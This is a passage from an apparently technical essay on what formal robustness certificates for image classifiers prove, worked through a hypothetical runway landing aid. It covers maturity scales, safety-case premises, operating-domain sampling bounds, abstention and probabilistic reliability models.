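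Levels are more useful for following one model over time, which is how Oberkampf and colleagues recommend using their scale. If the developers of the landing aid certify each new version on the same images at the same ε, the manager can learn something from a change in the result, although the manager would learn more from the certified share itself than from the level.

Combining several levels into one makes comparison harder still. Oberkampf and colleagues strongly advise against merging the six scores on their scale, and compare averaging them to calculating a chain's strength by averaging the strength of its links. They concede that managers will probably want a summary anyway, and suggest giving the minimum and maximum alongside the average. In their example of 24 scores across four subsystems, the average is 1.1 but the minimum is 0. The landing aid's developers could similarly report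 the certified share for occupied and clear runways separately.

### How a summary number changes the work

A level probably encourages some useful work. Without it, the developers might never have run a verifier and found the 90 counterexamples. Oberkampf and colleagues report that early assessments with their scale led to discussions that would not otherwise have taken place, and that assessors learned about parts of the work they had barely known.

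But a team can also look for the easiest way to earn the level. Research on randomized smoothing gives an example of what can go wrong. Researchers in this field often rank classifiers by average certified radius, which is the sum of the certified radii of all correctly classified test images divided by the total number of test images.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. For example, the program that always answers "clear" gives the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies of an image, so with noise of σ = 0.25 its certified radius is the maximum of 0.80. If half the test images show a clear runway, its average is 0.40. A real classifier with a radius of 0.58 on 70% of the images averages about 0.41.

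Doubling the noise to σ = 0.5 doubles the trivial program's average to 0.80. Noise makes a real classifier's task harder, but it doesn't affect a program that ignores the picture, so that program's average can grow without limit as the noise increases.

Sun and colleagues also prove that the average radius is extremely sensitive to improvements on easy images. This follows from the formula for the radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on how often the noisy copies get the winning label, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. At σ = 0.25, raising p from 99% to 99.9% on an easy image adds 0.19 to the radius, while raising it from 50% to 60% on a hard image adds only 0.06. A team that wants a higher average therefore gains more by working on images that the classifier already handles well.

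The researchers found that training methods designed to raise the average certified radius consistently reduced robustness on hard images. They then exploited this weakness by discarding hard images during training and emphasizing easy ones. The resulting classifier had the highest average certified radius reported for CIFAR-10, although they had not trained it for robustness on the full range of images.

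The average also depends on how much computing power a team has. With 100,000 noisy copies instead of 10,000, the maximum radius at σ = 0.25 rises from 0.80 to about 0.95 for the same classifier.

Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using the average. They suggest reporting how p is distributed over the test images instead, which would show how many are easy and how many are hard.

Their study concerns a research metric and doesn't establish that companies with maturity scales would behave the same way. But a level for "formally verified" is even easier to earn. A team can choose images with wide margins, pick ε = 1/255 and run the verifier. For the landing aid, the team would avoid images of small, distant aircraft in haze, which matter most to the safety engineer.

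### Recording rigour

The claim that a level records rigour is stronger, at least for a well-designed scale. Level 3 on Sandia's scale means that independent reviewers have examined the work. For level 4 in technical review, NASA also requires the reviewers or their agents to reproduce the outcomes.

Certificates suit this kind of review unusually well because a reviewer can rerun the same verifier or use a different one. If the verifier also outputs a proof, a simpler program can check it. In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) compared five approaches to judging simulations, including Sandia's and NASA's. They found that these rely largely on what teams report about their own work, and consider this a significant problem for models from outside suppliers. Checking certificates independently could remedy this weakness. An aircraft manufacturer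 that buys the landing aid could check the 700 proofs without trusting the supplier's account of them.

However, the words "robustness formally verified" record none of this. They apply equally to a result that two independent tools confirmed and to one from a verifier with an undiscovered bug, such as the version of Marabou that reported false proofs in 2023. Even a careful definition can leave doubt. The summary of Oberkampf and colleagues' report calls the level 2 reviewers external, but the main text calls them internal.

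*AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity scale for AI agents, offers a partial solution. Its overall level combines maturity and strength of evidence, but it also reports the two separately. The runway classifier's entry could likewise have one rating for what the developers did and another for how well anyone has checked it. The 700 proofs might then rate low for breadth and high for strength of evidence.

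### Setting a target by consequence

Sandia and NASA both let the people running a project decide which levels it needs. In one example from Oberkampf and colleagues, a project needs level 3 for uncertainty quantification but the assessor has awarded level 0, so the managers can see where to spend more money. At NASA, project managers and the agency's technical authority choose the levels based partly on how critical the decision is. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) proposes five levels for machine-learning systems and sets the expected level by how important a system is to the business. It recommends these levels mainly for large organisations without safety-critical applications.

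A maturity scale should keep the level a project needs separate from the level its work has earned. Otherwise, two teams with the same evidence would get different levels if failure were more serious for one of them. Oberkampf and colleagues considered a scale based on risk but rejected it, partly because risks are costly to estimate and decision makers differ in how much risk they will accept. In later Sandia slides, Goode and colleagues write that the consequences of an application determine its maturity level, although they may mean the level it needs.

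Higher stakes can justify asking for more of some kinds of evidence, such as a second independent review of the landing aid, but requiring a larger ε can make the aid less safe. How far a pixel may change before the picture shows something different depends on the camera, the weather and the size of the aircraft the aid must detect, not on the harm a runway collision would cause. If the company responded to the high stakes by requiring certificates at 16/255 instead of 2/255, it could end up with a network that misses aircraft a pilot might well have seen.

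## From certified inputs to the operating domain

The safety engineer's first sketch had four lines, from the verifier's report up to the claim that the aircraft will not land on an occupied runway. With the missing steps filled in, her argument has six premises:

1. The proofs hold for the network that runs in the aircraft.
2. The certified labels are correct.
3. The perturbation set contains the disturbances that occur in flight.
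4. The certified images stand for the operating domain, the conditions in which the landing aid has to work.
5. The system copes with images that have no certificate.
6. Correct labels keep the aircraft off occupied runways.

She wants to conclude from these premises that the landing aid is acceptably safe, but the verifier's report proves none of them. Rounding or preprocessing can make premise 1 false, premise 2 requires a correct label for every picture near a certified one, and premise 6 depends on what the pilot or autopilot does. The inference from 700 photographs to years of flying depends on premises 3 to 5.

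None of the six premises will always hold. The engineer can accept an occasional frame with too much noise if she knows how rare such frames are. She can't treat a premise she has left out the same way, because no measurement will reveal it.

### A safety argument in a theorem prover

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls an argument logically valid if its form alone guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) tested a machine-learning safety argument against this standard using PVS, a theorem prover that accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the stated premises.

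Their example is a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car. The detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and the car treats everything outside the box as free road. If the box is too small, the car may hit someone. They therefore add a step that makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, which is enough to correct the worst errors on the training images. Their first argument had one goal and two supporting claims:

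- **G1:** In the operating domain, the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian.
- **E1:** The training data faithfully approximate the operating domain.
- **E2:** On the training data, the enlarged box always covers the label, meaning the box that a person drew around the pedestrian.

G1 does not follow from E1 and E2, because E2 is about labels and G1 is about people, though many reviewers would probably pass the argument. Cheng and colleagues had to add E3, that every label in the training data contains the whole pedestrian, and E4, that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. Human readers assume E4 without noticing. From E2, E3 and E4 they proved a lemma, E5, that the enlarged box covers the pedestrian on every training image. E1 then extends E5 to the operating domain, which gives G1.

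E3 plays the same role as premise 2 in the engineer's argument. Assessors often score a safety argument by assigning a confidence to each piece of evidence and combining the numbers. Without E3, an assessor who was 100% confident in E1 and E2 might calculate 100% confidence in G1, even if careless annotators had left people's arms out of the labels. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a score is only an upper bound.

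The exercise helps less with E1. To make the proof work, they formalised "faithfully approximate" as a rule that whatever holds for the detector on all the training images also holds throughout the operating domain, which they admit is extremely strong. Read literally, the rule is absurd, because every training image has the property of being a training image, so E1 implies that the car will only ever see training images. A theorem prover can show that G1 follows from E1, but somebody still has to find a weaker version of E1 that is true. Premise 4 raises the same problem for the landing aid.

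### Where the proofs enter the York pattern

The engineer can base her argument on published templates. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), provides templates in Goal Structuring Notation for each of six stages, from setting the scope of the argument to deploying the model. Certificates belong in stage 5, model verification.

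The top claim of that stage, G5.1, is that the model meets a particular safety requirement. A team can support this claim by testing, formal verification or both, and must justify its choice. The team must also show that the people who verified the model were sufficiently independent of those who developed it.

The 700 proofs are evidence for claim G5.4, that the model satisfies certain formally specified properties. Even for this claim, the developers would have to specify the share of test images that keep their correct label, because not all of the runway classifier's test images do.

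Two other elements cover much of what the proofs leave open. Premises 3 and 4 belong in justification J5.2, which has to explain why the formal properties adequately represent the safety requirement. Claim G5.8 covers part of premise 1 by stating that the formal model matches the trained network and that the assumptions behind the verification are valid. The guidance does not develop G5.8 further. Premises 5 and 6 belong mostly to stage 6, deployment.

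The template makes these premises harder to forget, but completing it doesn't show that a team has met them. A team could fill in J5.2 with one sentence. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge how much that sentence must justify, remarking that a user learns little about how the network copes with rain from a proof for one image with pixel changes below 0.06 (about 15 brightness steps).

### Noise, fog and a moving camera

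Premise 3 can fail even for sensor noise, the disturbance that a per-pixel limit describes best. Suppose the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of one brightness step. About 1.2% of pixels will then be off by three steps or more, which is about 124 pixels in a frame of 10,000. Such a frame lies outside the perturbation set, so the certificate does not apply to it. With half as much noise, only about one frame in 175 would exceed the limit. The developers can measure their sensor's noise by photographing a fixed scene many times.

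Weather takes the picture much further from the original. Low sun can turn part of it white, and fog pulls every pixel towards the same grey, especially in distant objects. Water on the lens blurs some patches, and an insect hides whatever is behind it. When the aircraft banks, everything moves to different pixels. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that people would hardly notice a one-pixel shift, yet for most pictures it is a large change by any of the usual measures of distance. Such a shift might change a pixel at the edge of a white runway marking by 100 steps.

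Raising ε doesn't extend the certificate to changes such as dusk, because a per-pixel limit large enough to include them also includes every other change within that limit. Suppose that in the single-layer classifier with 10,000 weights of size 0.05, 5,100 weights are positive and 4,900 are negative. If dusk darkens the whole picture by 30 steps, most of the effects cancel. The margin falls by 200 × 0.05 × 30/255 ≈ 1.2, from 3 to 1.8, and the label stays the same. A certificate at ε = 30/255 would cover this picture, but it would also have to cover the coordinated change that flips the label at two steps, so no such certificate exists.

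Researchers get around this by describing a disturbance with a few numbers. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) studies an Airbus prototype that sorts small greyscale images, taken from taxiing aircraft, into "aircraft", "vehicle", "person" and "negative". The prototype labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. To check its robustness to brightness changes, the researchers put an extra layer in front of the network that adds the same unknown number to every pixel, so the verifier has one unknown to deal with instead of one for each of the 1,024 pixels.

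The prototype was considerably more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast, as expected from the arithmetic for the single-layer classifier. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since engineers can reduce some camera noise but can't control the light outdoors. They could check noise and brightness together. A hazy evening brings both noise and a change in contrast, but they couldn't check that combination because contrast multiplies the pixel values and verifiers typically support only linear operations. The analysis also reached its 80-hour limit on 48 of the 1,145 images.

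Rotation is harder to model because it moves content between pixels. As the angle changes, the brightness of each pixel follows a curve. Recent methods enclose that curve as follows:

1. Compute the rotated picture at a number of sample angles.
2. For each pixel, fit one straight line below the sampled brightness values and another above them.
3. Work out how far the curve could stray across either line between samples, using a limit on how fast it can change, and move the lines apart by that amount. With samples every 0.1° and a change of at most 50 steps per degree relative to the line, 2.5 steps are enough.
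4. Give the lines to an ordinary verifier, which now has one angle to consider, plus a little slack at each pixel.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, made this fast enough for larger networks. On CIFAR-10 photographs, their program took 7.6 seconds per image where an earlier one took 40 minutes, partly because it runs on a graphics processor. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the approach to a camera that moves or turns in three dimensions. The table shows some of the results from both papers:

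| Pictures | Disturbance | Certified | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Picture rotates by up to 30° either way | 98% | Cohen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Picture rotates by up to 10° either way | 65% | Cohen and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | Picture rotates by up to 5° either way | 18% | Cohen and colleagues |
| MNIST | Camera turns sideways by up to 5° | 25% | Durand and colleagues |
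| CIFAR-10 | Camera turns sideways by up to 5° | 7% | Durand and colleagues |
| Traffic signs | Camera turns sideways by up to 5° | 0% | Durand and colleagues |
| Runway approaches | Camera moves by up to 10 cm | 16% | Durand and colleagues |
| Runway approaches | Camera rotates by up to 1° | 1% | Durand and colleagues |

The last two rows, which come closest to the landing aid, concern a network that decides whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between continuing the approach and going around. For five images in six, there is no proof that the network's answer would stay the same after the aircraft moved 10 cm, a distance that a small aircraft landing at 30 metres per second covers in about three milliseconds. The developers did not try to make the network robust when they trained it, and one trained for robustness might do much better, but these figures cannot support premise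 3.

To handle a camera that changes position, Durand and colleagues assume that the scene is flat and that no object hides another. A runway meets the first assumption unless an aircraft is standing on it. Cohen and colleagues want to use their method to find runways in images, but so far it handles only classification.

### Does the small-change model deserve its place?

Gilmer and colleagues go further and doubt that research on tiny perturbations has much to do with security. They found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original. The most common example in the literature is a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. An attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a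 missing sign anyway. The same reasoning applies to the landing aid, since an attacker who could adjust individual pixels inside the aircraft's computer could presumably change the label directly.

Mangal and colleagues defend the small-change model partly on the grounds that methods for other disturbances build on it. The rotation certificates support this, since they end with a call to an ordinary verifier. Mangal and colleagues also argue that training against small pixel changes can also improve robustness to other disturbances. An engineer can't rely on this, because Durand and colleagues found that even networks trained to resist pixel attacks could be highly vulnerable to camera motion.

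They also argue that nobody can write down a general definition of "looks the same to a person". A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. This seems right, and it permanently limits premise 3. Proofs can cover disturbances that a formula can describe, such as changes in brightness or rotation. For an insect on the lens or an odd patch of fog, the engineer must either use test images or exclude those conditions from the operating domain.

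Whatever set she chooses, she should state it as a claim that could turn out false. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that robustness claims need a threat model, which specifies what an attacker can do, even outside security, because otherwise no experiment could contradict them. "The network is robust to noise" is too vague to refute, but a technician could refute "In daylight, this camera's noise stays within two steps" in an afternoon.

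### Seven hundred points in a very large space

Even if premise 3 holds, the proofs cover only pictures very close to the 700 photographs. A picture of 10,000 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256^10,000 possible versions. Each certificate covers at most 5^10,000 of them, so all 700 cover at most about one part in 10^17,090 of the input space. A billion more certificates would still leave almost all of it uncovered.

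Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, object to certificates on these grounds. They call the usual practice "data as specification" because it defines correct behaviour only in a small region around each known image. On MNIST, they found that any two images of the same digit are further apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition. Certificates around the training images therefore covered none of the test images.

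A larger ε would not have helped. The network mislabelled a picture only 0.2 away from one training image of a 1, and a test image of a 1 was further from that training image. Any region around the training image large enough to include the test image would also have included the mislabelled picture. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), which builds on this work, calls the data-as-specification approach "extremely overfitted".

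Geng and colleagues propose describing a class by the neuron outputs its images usually produce. For each neuron, they count how many training images of the digit 1 make its output positive. If at least 99% do, or at least 99% don't, they include the neuron and its usual state in the pattern for 1. The verifier Marabou then proved that the network gives the label 1 to every input that matches the pattern, however far it lies from any known image. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) matched the pattern.

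The pattern comes from the network itself. The proof shows that the network outputs "1" whenever certain neurons are on and others off, but not that every picture that produces this pattern is a 1. Premise 2 is therefore harder to defend here than for a small region around a labelled photograph, where a person can at least look at the picture at its centre.

A better answer to the objection is that volume is the wrong measure, because nearly all of the 256^10,000 pictures are static that no camera will ever record. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) defines coverage as the share of data that falls within at least one specification, and it treats a smaller specification volume as better. The engineer uses the photographs to estimate a share, as a pollster uses a thousand voters. She doesn't claim that flight images will fall inside the 700 regions, and practically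 none will.

Mangal and colleagues point to a standard tool for this, Hoeffding's inequality. If n images are independent random draws from the operating domain, the chance that the measured share exceeds the true one by t or more is at most

exp(−2nt²)

For n = 1,000 and a 5% chance of error, t is about 0.039, so with 95% confidence the network would be both right and certified on at least 66% of all images from the operating domain. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, so the size of the input space makes no difference.

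The guaranteed share depends on how the developers obtained the photographs. Frames from one landing resemble each other, so they are not independent draws. If the 1,000 images are 50 frames from each of 20 landings, the calculation has to use n = 20, and the guaranteed share drops from 66% to 43%. If the developers picked the photographs for their clarity, the inequality gives no guarantee.

An average can also hide a group of images on which the network does badly. Hawkins and colleagues require verification evidence to cover the relevant variations in conditions and their combinations. Four kinds of light, four of weather, five distances, three runway surfaces and three sizes of obstacle make 720 combinations, which is already more than the number of certificates. Public data can partly help, since *LARD 2.0* labels its runway images by whether the camera is inside the normal approach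 cone or in an extended band around it. A team could therefore report a separate certified share for each group.

The sampling argument implies that the plain accuracy of 95% already allows for ordinary noise, because the test photographs contain whatever noise the camera produced. The certified 70% also covers the worst noise within the limit. The certificates add little to an ordinary test unless the engineer is worried that someone may attack the system, or that the network fails only on combinations too rare to turn up in 1,000 photographs.

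She could try to avoid sampling by proving a property for every input, such as the confidence-based robustness mentioned earlier. But *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that existing verifiers for that property handled networks with at most tens of neurons, compared with thousands for local robustness. The paper presents a faster method, but it is still far from being able to verify an image classifier with thousands of neurons.

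### Frames without a certificate

The verifier produced no certificate for 280 of the 1,000 test images. The landing aid will receive similar images in flight, and premise 5 requires a plan for handling them.

The simplest plan is to use the network's label whether or not it is certified. Certificates then have no effect on what the aid does in flight, and the engineer has to defend the uncertified labels with ordinary test results, in which about one in nine of them was wrong.

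The other plan is to certify each frame in flight and abstain when certification fails, which requires a fallback to take over from the network. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) observes that researchers had concentrated on certification techniques and said little about this fallback or how it affects the rest of the system.

For the landing aid, the fallback could be to treat the runway as occupied and go around. If 28% of frames lack a certificate, those frames won't be spread at random, because haze that prevents certification of one frame will probably prevent it for the next. If they were, all ten frames in a given second would lack a certificate only about three times in a million. In the worst case, 28% of approaches would have no certified frame at all, and pilots would soon switch the aid off.

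The developers can reduce the amount of checking by requiring a certificate only for "clear". An "occupied" output leads to a go-around whether or not it is certified, so checking it gains nothing. If 450 of the 500 clear runways in the test set can be certified "clear", the other 50 would cause false alarms, a rate of 10% per frame. If only 250 can be certified, the rate is 50%.

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) offers another way to abstain less often, by letting developers specify which labels must not be confused. A classifier with the labels "aircraft", "vehicle" and "clear" might confuse the first two without danger, so a certificate could permit that confusion and rule out only a change to "clear". The paper reports fewer rejected inputs on several tasks.

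Some loss of availability is unavoidable. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that ordinary performance trades off against robustness no matter how one chooses the inputs to abstain on. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) describes the extreme case, a classifier that avoids mistakes by answering "don't know" even to natural inputs. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) therefore counts a rejection as a loss whose size depends on how far the input has been perturbed. A safety engineer also needs to account for rejections, because a go-around uses fuel and puts the aircraft back into traffic.

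An attacker can also force an abstention with a smaller perturbation than is needed to change the label. Suppose the single-layer classifier gives an image a margin of 5. The image is certified at ε = 2/255, which requires a margin above 500 × 2/255 ≈ 3.9. Shifting every pixel by one step (1/255) in the worst direction lowers the margin to about 3.0. The label is still correct, but the image is no longer certified, so the classifier abstains and the aircraft goes around. Changing the label would take more than two and a half steps.

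Whichever plan the developers choose, they have to count the abstentions. *Robust Privacy* (2026) warns that leaving them out overstates the guarantee. If the developers of the landing aid reported only that 97% of certified answers were right, a reader might not learn that the aid had no certified answer for more than a quarter of the test set.

A certificate computed in flight also does not show whether premise 3 or 4 has failed. A frame full of glare can have a large certificate for the wrong label. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require separate monitoring of the assumptions behind a model. In one of their examples, a car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The landing aid could switch itself off at dusk, in heavy rain or outside the approach path for which the developers collected images. This also reduces availability, but the pilot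 would often know before starting the approach that the aid will be off.

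## From certificates to a probability of failure

Regulators often state safety targets as rates. In aviation, a failure that could destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show one way to derive this figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten ways each to cause a catastrophe, and none of these 100 events should happen in the fleet's lifetime, each can occur at a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Systems that act only when needed have targets per demand instead. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the software that shuts down the reactor may fail on at most one demand in 1,000.

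These targets are probabilities because nobody can choose which inputs a system will receive. A certificate is a yes-or-no statement about one image and its close neighbours. To derive a rate from 700 such results, the safety engineer needs the operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input occurring in use.

### Weighting by use

Suppose that the 1,000 test images divide as follows, and that 40% of landings take place at dusk:

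| | Day | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 900 | 100 |
| Correct and certified | 684 (76%) | 16 (16%) |
| Correct, no certificate | 186 | 64 |
| Wrong label | 30 (3.3%) | 20 (20%) |
| Share of landings | 60% | 40% |

The certified share in use is then 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.52, not 0.70. The same weighting raises the estimated error rate from 5% to 10%.

The remaining 0.48 is an upper bound on the probability that the network mislabels a random image from real landings or would mislabel it after some change of at most 2/255 per pixel. This assumes that the correct label stays the same within each certified region.

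The bound also needs an allowance for sampling error. For a weighted share, Hoeffding's inequality replaces 1/n with the sum of w²/n over the groups, where w is a group's share of landings and n its number of test images. Here the sum is 0.36/900 + 0.16/100 = 0.002, which gives a margin of 0.055 at 95% confidence and raises the bound to about 0.535. Four-fifths of the 0.002 comes from the dusk images, although they make up only a tenth of the test set. With 600 day images and 400 dusk images, the margin would be 0.039.

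The 40% is an estimate too. If half of all landings were at dusk, the certified share would be 0.46.

Developers can weight counterexamples in the same way. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that a search that ignores the operational profile is likely to waste resources on adversarial examples that rarely or never occur in use. The dusk counterexamples may deserve attention first among the 90 for the runway network.

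The certified share can also change when a team retrains the model with a different random seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines this variation.

A bound of 0.48 is far too weak for any safety target, mainly because it pessimistically counts every image without a certificate as a failure. For example, the single-layer classifier has no certificate at 2/255 when the margin is 3, but if each pixel varies independently and evenly within that limit, the probability of a flip is below 10⁻¹²⁷⁰ by Hoeffding's inequality. A useful estimate must account for how often the network fails on uncertified inputs, as well as whether it can fail.

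### Adding up errors cell by cell

Dong and colleagues built a reliability model for this purpose, extending *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). They want to estimate λ, the probability that the classifier mislabels the next random input, in four steps:

1. Divide the input space into small cells. Each cell has to be smaller than the distance that separates inputs with different true labels, so that one true label applies throughout.
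2. Estimate Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in cell i. The researchers place a smooth bump over each known data point, add up the bumps, and multiply the height at the cell's centre by the cell's volume.
3. Estimate λᵢ, the share of inputs in cell i that the classifier mislabels, by running it on random points in the cell.
4. Add up the cells, weighting each by its probability: λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

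The bound of 0.48 comes from the same kind of sum, with an error of 0 for every certified image and 1 for every other image.

Their main example is a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so the researchers used cells 0.004 wide, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They also tried two artificial data sets of the same kind:

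| Data | Cells | Test error | Average error over cells | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens example, the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average, as it should be, because most mistakes occur near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common.

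The gap between the model's estimate and the test error is harder to explain. If the test points are a random sample from the operational profile, their error rate is already an unbiased estimate of λ. Yet the model's estimate is about a quarter of the test error for the Siemens data and about a tenth for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues take the low average over cells as a sign that the network is robust, but that doesn't explain why it misclassified 1.8% of the test points.

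The stated uncertainty also does not cover the difference between the estimate of λ and the test error. The upper bound on λ, at 97.5% confidence, is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. This bound follows from the paper's formula only if the figures listed as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be 0.88%, which is still only half the test error.

### Cells without data

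Part of the gap probably comes from how the model labels cells that contain no data. Counting mistakes in a cell requires knowing its true label. The researchers take this label from the labelled points in the cell, and if those points disagree, they cautiously set the cell's error to 1. In an empty cell, they run the classifier on random points and treat its most common answer as the true label.

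A classifier that is wrong throughout an empty cell therefore gets an error of 0 for that cell. Suppose there are 1,000 empty cells, all equally likely in use, and the classifier is wrong everywhere in 20 of them and on 5% of the points in another 40. Its true error rate is 2.2%, but the vote gives only 0.2%. The method can detect errors when a classifier gives different answers within a cell, but not when it is consistently wrong, so a program that always answers "clear" would get an error of 0 in every empty cell.

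To rule this out, Dong and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if there are regions where the classifier performs very badly, and suggest finding such regions or asking people to label more cells. But a safety assessment is supposed to establish whether such regions exist.

Their results fit this explanation, since the gap between λ and the test error is largest for the sparse data and smallest for the dense data. The smooth bumps may also contribute. In the Siemens example their width parameter was 0.2, or 50 cells, which spreads probability away from the crowded areas where mistakes occur.

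### Photographs and vehicles

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so checking every cell is impossible for photographs. Dong and colleagues instead trained a second network to describe each picture with a few numbers (8 for handwritten digits, 16 for CIFAR-10) and to rebuild the picture from them. They estimated the operational profile in terms of those numbers, rebuilt the pictures, and sampled the errors within a fixed distance of some randomly selected rebuilt pictures.

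| Network | Distance | Test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 0.3 | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Digits, trained to resist attacks | 0.3 | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.1 | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist attacks | 0.1 | 16.28% | 9.7% |

This version no longer needs votes for empty cells, but it examines only the regions around known pictures. For the digits, the researchers took 70,000 samples, which matches the number of pictures in the whole collection, including 60,000 training images. If the sample included training images, that would help explain why the estimates are so far below the test errors.

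On CIFAR-10, the two measures rank the networks in opposite order. The attack-resistant network makes nearly twice as many mistakes on the test photographs, but its estimated λ is less than a third of the ordinary network's. The rankings differ because the distance of 0.1 lets every pixel vary at random by about 25 brightness steps. The researchers based that distance on how far apart photographs with different labels are, not on the noise of any camera. If a camera's noise rarely exceeds two steps, the ordinary network may well be more reliable.

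They also applied the model to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage, and to a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs. Training against attacks improved the underwater vehicle's estimated reliability. For the robot, it reduced the average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and the researchers warn that such a large loss can make a system less reliable overall. The estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 ordinary random samples in a simpler case, a decision tree that uses 11 inputs to predict how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients.

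### What a proof adds to a cell

If a certificate covers a whole cell and the label is right, λᵢ is exactly 0. For a certificate that covers only part of a cell, Dong and colleagues suggest a cautious estimate that assumes inputs are spread evenly over the cell. If the proved region fills a share v of the cell, then

λᵢ ≤ 1 − v

(The paper sets λᵢ to v itself, which must be a slip, since a larger proof would then count as a larger error.)

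In two dimensions this can help a little. A proved square half as wide as its cell fills a quarter of it, so the error is at most 0.75. But for an image with 10,000 pixels, a cell only 1% wider than the certificate makes v about 10⁻⁴³, and the bound is practically 1. A certificate for an image is therefore useful in this formula only if it covers the whole cell.

In the researchers' own experiments, the evidence came from sampling. They tried a formal verifier on one cell for each of the four networks in the table above, and it verified none of the four cells. Sampling gave an error of 0.42 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and less than 10⁻¹⁸ for the other three. Nobody could observe such rare mistakes directly, so the method reaches them in stages. It finds the 10% of random points closest to causing a mistake, samples around those, and repeats. A mistake that takes 18 stages to reach has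 a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸.

For the landing aid, the certificates don't change the error estimate, although they would still matter against an attacker. The engineer could combine them with the test results by using an error of 0 for certified images and the observed error for the others. All 50 mistakes are among the images without a valid certificate for the right answer, so the sum is 0.6 × 30/900 + 0.4 × 20/100 = 0.10, the same as the weighted test error.

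### Seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues state their assumptions openly, so an engineer can check each one against the landing aid:

| Assumption | How it could fail for the landing aid |
|---|---|
| True labels are constant within some distance, and the data are sufficient to estimate it | A six-pixel aircraft may differ from empty asphalt by less than any two pictures in the data |
| The data represent the operational profile | 10% of the test images show dusk, but 40% of landings take place then |
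| Each cell has a single true label | The faint aircraft and the empty runway may share a cell |
| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | It may miss every small aircraft against a low sun |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Haze changes neighbouring pixels together |
| The estimates of all Opᵢ and λᵢ are independent | A bug in the verifier could spoil hundreds of certificates at once |
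| For photographs, the limited number of sampled cells is the main source of uncertainty | The share of landings at dusk may be less certain than that |

If errors in different cells depend on each other, the estimate of λ can still be right on average, but its stated uncertainty is too small. Data that misrepresent the operational profile are a more serious problem because they make the estimate itself wrong. The researchers suggest several remedies for this, such as reweighting the data or updating the profile during operation. They doubt that any other reliability model for machine learning achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions.

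Later papers address parts of the problem. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) is a guide to methods that estimate how often disturbances cause mistakes, and *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) seeks probabilistic guarantees that extend beyond single inputs. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) compares certificate-style checks with actual failures in neural interfaces, which translate signals from the body into commands. In these interfaces, the label is only a noisy stand-in for what the user intended, so the true label may be uncertain even in a cell with data.

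### Doubt about the proof itself

So far, the calculation has treated every certificate as true. Suppose the developers improve the landing aid until valid certificates, together with the other evidence, imply a wrong answer on one approach in 1,000. The engineer is 95% sure that the certificates are valid for the installed system. If they aren't, she expects a failure rate of 0.05. The total is

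0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345

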